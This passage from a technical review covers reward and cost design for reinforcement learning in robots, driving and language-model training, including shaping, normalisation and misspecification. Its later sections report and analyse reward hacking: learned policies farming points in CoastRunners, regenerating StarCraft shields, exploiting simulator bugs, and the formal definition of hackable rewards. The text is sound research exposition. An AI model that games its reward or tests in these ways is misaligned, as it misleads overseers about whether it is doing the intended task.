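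Training programs usually tie the increase in penalties to the robot's progress. Seo and colleagues raise the penalties as runs get longer, and report that this makes exploration much simpler. *GeCCo* (2025) starts them at zero and raises them with a difficulty level. The level goes up when the robot completes at least ten stages of its task in a run, and down when it completes fewer than five.

The final weight still affects what a policy learns. In *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025), a policy adds corrections to a gait learned from recorded motion, and a single penalty limits the size of those corrections. In six training runs with penalty weights from 0 to 100, weights above 10 made the robot worse at high steps and steep slopes. With weights below 0.001, the robot often reached its goal but did not keep to the recorded style of movement.

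The method in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adjusts the weights throughout training instead of following a schedule. Trained with only the main reward, a simulated four-legged robot tilted by more than 30 degrees with an estimated probability of 0.85. The adaptive method was one of three that broke the limits fewer than three times in over 25,000 time steps, and it had the highest main reward of the three.

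### What the sum hides

Because gradients add, terms that pull a policy in different directions partly cancel. Suppose a policy has two parameters. The task term improves fastest in the direction (1, 0), and the penalty term in the direction (−0.8, 0.6). The summed gradient is (0.2, 0.6), so the update improves the task only a fifth as much as the task's own gradient would.

The gradients of the cost terms cancel exactly at the best policy for the sum, since otherwise a small change to the policy would lower the sum. They can also cancel at a poor policy, such as one that keeps the system still. A learner that receives only the sum cannot distinguish a small gradient caused by conflicting terms from one caused by terms that can barely be reduced further.

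Differences in scale cause another problem. PPO implementations usually divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation to keep the size of updates stable. If two cost terms have independent advantages with standard deviations of 100 and 1, their sum has a standard deviation of √(100² + 1²), or about 100.005. Dividing by this reduces the first term's standard deviation to almost exactly 1 and the second's to about 0.01, so the second term has almost no influence on the policy, even if the designer considers it essential.

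### Separate critics and separate scales

One remedy is to give each term, or each group of related terms, its own critic. All the critics evaluate the same policy, so they avoid the error that trapped the delivery robot at its fork. Each group g then has its own advantage A_g, and the policy uses

A = the sum over g of α_g · (A_g − mean of A_g) / (standard deviation of A_g),

where α_g is a new weight for the group. In the example above, both terms now have a spread of 1, and the designer sets their influence through α.

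Using separate critics or critic outputs for different groups of rewards has become common for legged robots. *GUIDE* (2026) separates rare rewards for completing the task from frequent rewards for progress. *PUMA* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot for parkour, has separate critics for the task, the footholds and the penalties. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses a separate critic for the timing of foot contacts because those rewards are comparatively sparse. In *APEX* (2025), one critic output covers the task and the penalties, another covers imitation of recorded motion, and each has an α of 0.5.

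Normalising the advantages matters as much as separating the critics. If the critics were exact, adding their unnormalised advantages would give the same result as a single critic, because values under one policy add. But normalising discards the overall scale of each group's weights. If a designer multiplies every weight in one group by ten, its advantages and their standard deviation both grow tenfold, so the update stays the same. The effective weights also change during training. When nearly every run satisfies a requirement, its advantages have a small spread, and dividing by that spread magnifies the remaining differences, including noise.

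The same problem arises in training language models. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, generates several answers to a question, adds up each answer's rewards and normalises the totals within the group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer fails both checks, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one check or both. Normalising each reward before adding them gives 0.71 for passing one and 1.41 for passing both. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, this change raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one small model and 2.3% for another, and kept more of the answers short.

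Some differences still disappear when two of three answers pass only the first check and the third passes only the second. The two normalised rewards are then exact opposites, so they cancel if their weights are equal, although Liu and colleagues say that their method preserves a signal in this case. They also found that a model often optimises the easier of two rewards whatever their weights. Giving the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold worked better than increasing the weight on the harder one.

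### Removing conflicts between gradients

Separate critics also make it possible to compute a gradient for each term. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, use this to give task terms priority over penalties. If a penalty's gradient g₂ points against a task's gradient g₁, meaning that g₁·g₂ is negative, their algorithm replaces g₂ with

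g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₁|²) g₁,

which removes the part that opposes the task. Two tasks in conflict, or two penalties, are adjusted symmetrically, as in an earlier method called PCGrad. The table applies both methods to the two-parameter example.

| Method | Update | Gain on the task | Gain on the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Symmetric adjustment | (0.36, 1.08) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
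| Priority to the task | (1, 0.6) | 1 | −0.44 |

Because the two gradients have equal length, the symmetric adjustment only lengthens the step. Giving the task priority changes the step's direction, and here it makes the penalty worse. The algorithm therefore no longer strictly follows the designer's weighted sum. It also protects a task with a very small gradient, because the adjustment depends on the direction of g₁, not its length. This protection matters because Munn and colleagues, unlike *APEX*, preserve the relative sizes of the advantages when they normalise.

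They compared their algorithm with PPO on 13 simulated robot tasks, using ten runs of each, and scored both on the original summed reward. Their algorithm had the higher average score on ten tasks, and the average improvement was 4.6%. Most of that came from two tasks. The score for a running humanoid rose from 277 to 330, and the score for Digit, a two-legged robot that walks while moving its arms, rose from 23 to 33. Scores on the other eleven tasks improved by an average of only 0.6%, and one of them, for walking on rough ground with the Unitree Go2, was significantly worse. Digit also had by far the most conflict, averaging about 31 pairs of opposing gradients, and the improvement tended to be larger on tasks with more conflicts.

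Munn and colleagues then added style objectives, such as stride length and hip height, to a running task and a throwing task. The full method improved on PPO by an average of 79.7% for running but only 2.6% for throwing, or 41.2% across the two tasks. Without priority, the method did 17.3% worse than PPO, and separate critics alone did 12.0% worse. The full method scored higher than PPO on the weighted sum even though it departs from that sum, which suggests that PPO was settling on poor policies. The full method lengthened training by up to 54%, and Munn and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

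## What mistakes do hand-written cost functions contain?

Every method so far takes the written cost as given. That cost can differ from the intended objective because a term is wrong or missing, or because terms that each look sensible interact badly when the software sums them over a run.

### Wrong terms and missing terms

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts errors into three types. Its main example is a traffic controller that should keep commutes short and limit carbon emissions by keeping accelerations small.

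*Misweighting* means that the cost includes the right requirements but weights them wrongly relative to each other. If the weight on acceleration is too small, the cars emit more carbon than the designer would accept. The cart from the first section is not very sensitive to misweighting. If its intended weights are equal, making the effort weight four times too large raises the cost under the intended weights by only 13%, and making it four times too small raises it by 7%. A robot that has to choose between a few distinct options can be far more sensitive.

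An *ontological* error uses the wrong measure for the right concept. Congestion, for example, can be measured by average commute time or average velocity, which usually improve together. But suppose 20 cars on a highway drive at 30 metres per second while another waits on the ramp, and all 21 would drive at 28 if it merged. The average velocity is 28 with the merge and 28.6 without it. Over a trip of 2.8 kilometres, merging gives everyone a commute of 100 seconds. If the car waits ten minutes first, the average commute rises to 122 seconds. A longer wait would raise the average commute further, without limit, but the average velocity during the wait would stay at 28.6.

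A cost function has a *scope* error when it applies its measure to too small a part of the world. If a city monitors traffic speed only on its highways, because sensors everywhere would cost too much, a controller can raise the measured speed by pushing congestion onto local streets.

The cost can also leave out a requirement. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that is rewarded for progress but not for passenger comfort, and so may accelerate and brake harshly. An omitted term has the same effect as a term with zero weight, but retuning cannot fix it because there is no weight to raise. If the cart's designer omits the effort term, the best controller under the remaining cost is the one-step jump, whose cost under the intended weights is 24% higher than necessary. The boundary between the types of mistake is not sharp.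 Pan and colleagues constructed nine faulty rewards and classed one that ignores the political cost of pandemic restrictions as ontological, though it fits better as an omission.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) shows that a reward with some terms left out is rarely safe, in the sense that a better score on it never means a worse score on the full reward. If the learner may choose any policy, including randomised ones, two rewards that rank policies differently can have this property only if one of them is constant. The cart's jump is an example of an unsafe omission, since it has a lower distance total than the optimal policy but a higher full cost. Non-trivial safe pairs of rewards always exist when the learner can choose only from a finite set of policies.

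### Counting the same thing twice

If two terms apply the same norm to the same residual, the requirement gets the sum of their weights, because w₁n(r) + w₂n(r) = (w₁ + w₂)n(r). Writing the cart's distance term twice is the same as setting q = 2, which raises K from 0.618 to 0.732.

In practice the overlap is usually partial and harder to see. Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both penalize crash damage to the car, but the collision penalty also covers harm to people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear, so deleting either would leave something out. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other objects and damage to the car, and then dropping the last part.

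Rewards for walking robots have similar overlaps. The 23-term reward in *Shape Your Body* penalises joint velocity, torque and power. Since mechanical power is torque times velocity, a fast and forceful movement is penalised three times. This does little harm if the designer tunes the weights by watching the robot, since she will adjust them until she likes the combined penalty. It becomes a problem if she derives each weight separately from a price or an acceptable limit, or if a colleague later lowers one weight and expects the whole penalty to fall.

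### Helper terms that change the best behaviour

A learner that receives reward only for success may rarely receive any, so designers add terms for behaviour that tends to lead to success, a practice called *reward shaping*. This breaks a rule that Knox and colleagues take from the standard textbooks, that a reward should specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. One of the driving rewards they examined penalises changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A car that uses more fuel to reduce collisions may be doing what the designer wants, because she cares about both outcomes, but a car that collides because it stayed in its lane is not.

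Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example of a bonus that rewards the wrong behaviour. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions. Each move between them costs 1, and moving from the last position to the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still costs 1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can earn an unlimited reward by going back and forth forever.

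Whether the bonus does harm also depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, going straight to the goal from the first position has a value of 103, while going back and forth forever has a value of 51, so the best policy still finishes. With a factor of 0.999, the values are 106 and 501, so going back and forth is better.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which helper terms are safe. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and adds to the reward for each step from x to x′

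F(x, x′) = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x),

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that the same policies are then optimal with and without F, whatever the dynamics and the original reward, provided that the end of a run receives the treatment described below. Without further assumptions about the dynamics and the reward, no other kind of helper term has this guarantee.

The reason is that the added terms cancel along a run. Their discounted total over T steps is

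[γΦ(x(1)) − Φ(x(0))] + γ[γΦ(x(2)) − Φ(x(1))] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(x(T)) − Φ(x(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(x(T)) − Φ(x(0)).

Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so only the first and last potentials remain in the total. The policy cannot change the first, because the starting state is fixed. In an endless run with γ < 1 and bounded Φ, the last term shrinks to zero, so every policy's total from a given start shifts by the same amount, −Φ(x(0)). This shift keeps the ranking of policies the same, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

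For the bicycle, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 at the four positions give the same bonus of 3 for moving forward. But they also add a penalty of 3 for moving back, so a round trip has a total cost of 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

Runs that end need more care, because no later step subtracts the last potential, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the robot starts 10 metres away and γ is 1. If the software keeps the potential of the final state, a robot that crashes 1 metre from the goal gains 9 from the shaping, while one that stands still gains nothing. If it sets the final potential to zero, both gain 10, so the shaping does not change their ranking. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that when the potential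 is a trained network, the designer has to impose this zero explicitly, because training does not guarantee it.

The drawback of the zero is that, if only the goal earns a reward, all runs from the same start that miss the goal have the same total, however close they came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore suggests that a designer might give up the guarantee for faster learning. Another option is to use an unsafe bonus but shrink it to zero by the end of training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that researchers proposed this after finding that an existing method, which converts arbitrary bonuses into potentials instead, altered the best policy.

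The theorem does not determine which potential helps most. Klassen points out that the ideal choice is the value function of the best policy, since the shaped problem then has an optimal value of zero everywhere and the learner needs to look only one step ahead. The terminal cost of 1.618x² played the same role for the cart. A designer who knew the value function exactly would not need to learn, but a rough estimate can also help. For a grid on which 80% of moves succeed, Klassen uses the potential −d/0.8, where d is the distance to the goal.

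Potential-based terms have shown smaller gains on robots. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares them with ordinary helper terms on a humanoid and finds that they speed up learning only marginally, but that the results depend much less on how the designer scales the terms. The theorem makes this plausible, since any multiple of a potential is also a potential.

### When the controller can end the run

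Many simulators stop a run when the robot falls or succeeds. The policy then controls how long the running cost accumulates, so failing early can give a lower total cost than succeeding. Suppose a robot needs 20 steps to reach its target, each step adds a cost of 1, and a fall ends the run with a penalty of 5. Walking to the target has a total cost of 20, while falling on the first step has a total cost of 1 + 5 = 6, so the best policy is to fall immediately.

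The same robot would finish if it started 4 steps from the target, because 4 is less than 6. A designer who tests only short tasks would miss the error. The penalty for falling has to exceed 19 if the robot starts 20 steps away, and 39 if it starts 40 steps away. If no step costs more than 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no run can cost more than 100, so a penalty above 100 is enough for any distance.

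Positive rewards create the opposite bias. A bonus at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed finish (*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, 2026). A bonus that the robot can collect only once does not build up this way, but it can still change which run is best. Adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change which run is best if all runs have the same fixed length, but when the policy can end the run, the constant affects whether stopping early or continuing gives the higher total reward.

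A common fix for falling is to replace any negative reward at a step with zero, as *Shape Your Body* does for most of its reward. Continuing is then never worse than stopping. The fix works only if the reward has a positive term. In the example above, every step would be worth zero, as would the fall, so the robot would have no reason to do anything.

Clipping also stops some penalties from lowering the reward. The table shows three two-step runs in which the robot earns 1 per step for tracking, before penalties.

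| Penalties at the two steps | Total without clipping | Total with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 and 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 and 10 | −8 | 1 |

If each step's total reward is clipped at zero, a step whose total is already negative incurs no further penalty for getting worse. A policy can therefore do well by concentrating rough behaviour in a few very bad steps, much as it can under a risk-seeking transformation of the cost. If success ends the run, clipping also encourages delay, because every extra step earns zero or more. The clipped reward is also no longer the sum of its terms, so the values of separate critics no longer add up to the value that the learner maximises.

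### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues looked for such errors in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. The sample included every paper on the topic that they found at top robotics and machine learning conferences and journals. They reconstructed the full reward function for ten of the publications, usually by writing to the authors.

They judged that 13 of the 19 rewards contained shaping, such as bonuses for staying near the centre of the lane or for overtaking. Eight of these 13 came from the ten papers they studied closely. None of those eight papers separated the shaping from the true objective or discussed whether it was safe, and only two acknowledged using it.

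A simpler check compares the reward for a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination with the reward for a car that stays parked. Staying parked is obviously better, but the crash scored higher in seven of the nine reward functions, out of ten, for which the comparison could be calculated.

The remaining two rank these runs correctly, but that does not reveal how much risk they tolerate. For this, Knox and colleagues add a third run, a completed trip, and find the probability p of success at which driving and staying parked have equal expected scores:

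score(parked) = p · score(trip) + (1 − p) · score(crash).

Suppose a completed 10-kilometre trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0 and a crash halfway scores −50. Then p is 1/3, or two crashes for every completed trip, which is one crash per 10 kilometres driven. A car that crashes less often than that would score better than a parked one. To require a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to score a crash at about −10 million.

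For comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still score as well as a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training.

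A practical argument for lenient penalties is that a learner that still drives badly may respond to a severe penalty by never moving, like the walking robot that learns to stand still. Knox and colleagues answer that the penalty can start small here too, as long as it ends at a value that reflects how bad a collision is.

They also tried to write better terms themselves and found it difficult. An obvious measure of progress, the fraction of the route completed, gives the same score to a taxi that always stops halfway as to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though most passengers would prefer the second. They suggest combining terms by expressing them all in money. Some prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life in 2020.

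Readers of the original papers could rarely have done these checks, because only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. Eight sets of authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the learned policy looked satisfactory.

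### What trial and error does to a reward

A reward adjusted until one algorithm performs well may suit only that algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The reward has four values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

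Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' accumulated scores during training. They then changed one setting, ranked the rewards again and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order). The agreement between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07. With one reward, agents' scores over the whole of training averaged roughly 94,000 at 0.8 but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

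Some of this reflects a change in the task, since the discount factor can change which policy is best. The learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves the estimates, cannot change the best policy, but agreement between two learning rates was only 0.11. Across 107 rewards written by experts, all correct at least when food and water are close together, agreement between pairs of four algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the task's own score, with no helper terms.

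The experts were 30 people from four American research universities, mostly doctoral students, who had used reinforcement learning in research or passed an advanced course in it. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could train agents to test these choices. Booth and colleagues paid each expert $40 and offered another $10 to those whose agents finished in the top ten. The first 12 experts worked on a 6 × 6 grid and the other 18 on an easier 4 × 4 grid.

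| Finding | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Tried at least two rewards | 93% |
| Added helper terms, although the algorithms could learn without them | 97% |
| Final reward correct with food and water in adjacent corners | 83% |
| Final reward correct with food and water in opposite corners | 47% |

Most of the errors came from treating the reward as a grade for each situation. Speaking aloud as they worked, 83% of the experts at some point ranked the four combinations of hunger and thirst from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. With these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, earning about 0.3 per step, even though the ranking looks reasonable. If the food is nine steps away, the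 agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way and then loses 1 per step until it gets back to the water.

Booth and colleagues also checked the experts' rewards for overfitting. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms for one that scored 1,031. But the test replaced each expert's own algorithm and settings with standard ones, so it does not show that the final reward was better under the expert's own settings. Some of the 15 may have chosen a worse reward without overfitting.

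Trial-and-error reward design is also widespread outside the laboratory task. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way.

### Help for designers

The drop from 83% to 47% between layouts matches how *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes reward design. The designer picks weights that give good behaviour in the situations she has in mind, then revises them each time she meets a situation where they fail, sometimes after the robot is already in use. He and Dragan's software looks for the situations that would reveal most about what she wants and shows them to her during development. In a simplified driving simulator, this improved the car's behaviour in new situations more quickly.

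Designers can also check a reward against people's judgments before training. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for a simulated Moon landing. All 11 saw 15 pairs of video clips, with the clip an expert preferred marked in each pair. They also saw the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six were also shown a score for how well their weights matched the expert's preferences. Without ties, this score is the number of pairs ranked correctly minus the number ranked wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs, so 12 correct out of 15 gives 0.6.

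Policies trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it. Muslimani and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but with groups of six and five participants, the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Participants with the score also reported a 30% lower mental workload, though they still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

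## When does a learned policy exploit the mistakes?

A policy trained on a faulty reward can behave badly because it has optimised that reward well or because training missed a better policy. Only the first is exploitation, and it requires the designer to correct the reward, while the second requires her to improve the training. The robot's behaviour can look the same in both cases.

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, separates the two by computing the optimum of the written reward and comparing it with the learned policy. The example is a 5 × 5 grid on which a robot needs eight moves to reach a goal. The goal earns 10, every other move costs 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. The grid also has pits that end the run, and a robot can reach one in four moves. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives a positive reward R for entering a pit. The two options are then worth

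goal: 0.95⁷ · 10 − 0.1 · (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.38

pit: 0.95³ · R − 0.1 · (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857R − 0.285.

The pit is better only if R is above 7.77. Jueng ran Q-learning ten times on either side of that threshold:

| Pit reward | Value of the goal | Value of the pit | Best policy | Learned policy, all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | Goal | Pit |
| +20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | Pit | Pit |

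The robot exploits the mistake when the reward is +20. With a reward of +5, it keeps falling into the nearer pit before it can learn about the goal, so it fails to optimise the written reward. Jueng at first thought this was exploitation as well.

Nobody can compute the optimal policy for a humanoid, but it is often possible to compare the bad policy with one the designer would accept. If the bad policy earns more written reward, the written reward ranks the two wrongly, and better training cannot be expected to help. If it earns less, training has failed to find a better policy.

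### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues tested in 2022 whether more capable learners exploit faulty rewards more. For each of nine faults they wrote two rewards, one for training the policy and one that represented the intended objective, which they used only for evaluation. They worked with four simulated tasks:

- In the traffic task, the policy controls the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers, at a highway merge or a bottleneck.
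- In the pandemic task, it raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions each day in a city modelled on Austin, Texas.
- In the glucose task, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river.

They then varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task, and checked whether the intended reward fell as the networks grew.

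| Task | Fault in the written reward | Type of error | Intended reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average velocity instead of commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
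| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | Weight | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost ignored | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Measure | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Measure | Yes | No |

The intended reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five it fell abruptly at some network size. It fell for one of the four wrong weights, three of the four wrong measures and the single scope error. This fits the cart example, where wrong weights did little harm, but nine faults that the researchers chose are too few to give a general rate.

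The clearest case is the highway merge from the previous section, with average velocity as the written reward. Policies with small networks let their car merge, while policies with larger networks stopped it on the ramp, which raised the average velocity but made the average commute much longer. A designer who had tested only small networks would not have seen the problem. Later in the study, Pan and colleagues used a policy with a single hidden layer of four units as their trusted policy for this task.

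In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it meant restricting people before they could see signs of an outbreak, which Pan and colleagues count as a political cost.

The glucose result is more debatable. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The higher cost is bad for a patient who has to minimise expense, but many patients would prefer the safer treatment. Whether a policy is exploiting its reward depends on the intended objective, which the researchers chose here.

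The study's table and text seem inconsistent for Riverraid. The table shows no fall in the intended reward when the smoothness term is underweighted, but the text describes an experiment in which longer training on that underweighted reward first raised the intended reward and then lowered it. The most likely explanation is that the table covers only network size, though the plots in the appendix do not resolve this. If the longer training is counted, the intended reward fell in six of the nine cases and for two of the four wrong weights.

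The other Riverraid reward, for surviving while shooting as little as possible, worked better than one might expect. Pan and colleagues used the game's score as the intended reward, and larger networks scored more because they flew more skilfully and so earned more points for passing checkpoints. But some policies found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game went on, and they earned a high written reward by doing nothing. A trend of better results with larger networks can therefore hide individual policies that exploit a fault.

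A policy's capability depends on more than network size. When the traffic policy could choose accelerations more finely, the written reward stayed about the same and the intended reward fell. More testing for infections, which gave the pandemic policy better information, had a similar but weaker effect.

Checking that the two rewards are correlated does not reliably catch such faults. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy and found it strongly positive in most cases, including some where the intended reward fell. Of the cases they tested, only the merge with average velocity had a negative correlation. A correlation over one policy's runs gives little information about a different policy. For example, faster traffic usually means shorter commutes when all the cars merge, but this may not hold under a policy where some of them don't.

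### A planner that fell over

Exact planners exploit mistakes too, as the bicycle and the robot that falls on purpose showed in the previous section. Meser, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) report what looks like another case, on a realistic robot, in *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control*. They took rewards from HumanoidBench, a set of 27 tasks for a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid, and minimised the corresponding costs with the MPC software of Howell and colleagues. On the walking task, the controller did well for the two seconds that the evaluation normally lasts, but its median reward dropped almost to zero when the run continued.

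Meser and colleagues then added cost terms for head height, balance, posture, facing direction, speed and effort. The new controller kept the original HumanoidBench reward at its maximum of 1 throughout the longer run.

The planner looked only 0.35 seconds ahead, and even an object in free fall takes 0.45 seconds to drop one metre. A plan could therefore set the robot toppling and end before the fall lowered the reward. The paper attributes the toppling to a reward that gives too little information and a short evaluation that does not require balance at the end, but the planner did not know when the evaluation would stop.

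The horizon cannot be the whole explanation, because the controller with the added terms apparently used the same one. Those terms raised the cost as soon as the robot began to lose balance, so the controller did not need a horizon long enough to include the fall. Erez and colleagues described this trade-off between horizon and detail. Running the original reward with a longer horizon or a good terminal cost would show whether the reward is adequate for a planner that can look further ahead, but Meser and colleagues do not report such a test.

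In the comparison at the start of this section, walking steadily earns far more of the written reward over the longer run than falling does, so the HumanoidBench reward ranks the two controllers correctly. The planner did badly on that reward because it was minimising a different objective, a sum over 0.35 seconds. The experiment shows that optimisation can produce this kind of failure without learning, but it is weak evidence that the walking reward itself is exploitable. The section on language models covers a 2026 benchmark that did find exploitable HumanoidBench rewards.

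In another task, where the robot pushes a box to a target, the simulation stops as soon as the box arrives. The robot lunged at the target and ended in a posture it could not recover from. The reward did not discourage this because the run was already over. Yet here too, the controller with added terms got a higher HumanoidBench score.

### Cases from a catalogue

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of which the researchers involved describe there for the first time. The cases help to show what makes a mistake exploitable, but they cannot be used to estimate how often exploitation happens, because the editors chose them for being surprising.

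The best-known case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also score points by hitting targets. A learned policy found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the policy scored about 20% more than human players. This counts as exploitation under the weaker comparison, because people who raced as intended earned less of the written reward. Dharna and colleagues point out that the same reward would probably have done no harm on a course without the lagoon. A designer therefore has to consider the environment when judging a reward.

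A team that trained groups of fighters in the game StarCraft II made a similar mistake. It rewarded damage to enemy units, but some have shields that regenerate. The learned policies let the shields recover and then attacked them again. Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and a shield of 50. Destroying it directly earns 150, while letting the shield recover fully ten times before destroying it earns 650. A reward that also subtracted the shield points recovered would give 150 either way, because it would be the change in a potential, like the safe helper terms of Ng, Harada and Russell.

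In other cases the reward was reasonable but the simulation had a flaw:

- The same StarCraft fighters, trained without helper terms, learned to leave the area in which the learned policy had control. The game's built-in AI then took over and won for them.
- In a game of hide-and-seek, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever, until the researchers enclosed the playing area. Later, the seekers found that they could stand on a box and move it by applying force to themselves, which let them ride over the hiders' walls.
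- A policy trained inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom moved in such a way that the imitation's monsters never fired. The real game has no such trick.

Correcting the reward would not fix these faults, although a penalty can sometimes make one unprofitable.

Rules for ending a run can also hide a fault in the reward. Researchers who study walking usually stop the simulation when a humanoid's body drops below a certain height. One team, which had assumed that a robot could not move without foot contact, removed this rule and searched for behaviours with every possible amount of contact. The humanoid fell over at once and slid along on its hips, with almost no contact from either foot. The usual rule prevents this behaviour even when the reward would allow it, so changing the rule may expose an error in an old reward.

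Search methods other than reinforcement learning can also exploit mistakes, including flaws outside software. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* describes a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm designed a physical circuit that was supposed to generate a steady signal. The circuit achieved a near-perfect score by picking up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own.

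### When two rewards can disagree

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* turns the comparison of two policies into a definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average totals of a policy π under two rewards. The rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The written and intended rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises the total written reward but lowers the total intended reward. If no change does this, they are unhackable.

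The paper illustrates this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the intended reward is 1 for each clean room. If the written reward counts only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because the written reward ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable as long as the robot just picks which rooms to clean, because omitting one of three equally important rooms never reverses the order of two choices.

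This safety disappears if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the written reward and 1 on the intended one. Cleaning the whole house one day in six and doing nothing on the other days earns an average of 1/3 on the written reward and 1/2 on the intended one. The second policy therefore scores higher than the first on the written reward but lower on the intended one.

The same construction explains the general result mentioned in the previous section. If two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither rates all policies equally, then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions gives every level in between. If a third policy were at different levels under the two rewards, some mixture would lie between those levels, making it better than the third policy under one reward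 and worse under the other. Every policy must therefore be at the same level under both rewards, so they rank all policies identically.

The paper proves the same result for policies that depend only on the current state. The proof uses the fact that a policy's total is linear in how often it visits each state and input. The result also holds for smaller sets of policies, such as all those within a given margin of the optimum, so a designer cannot avoid it by considering only good policies.

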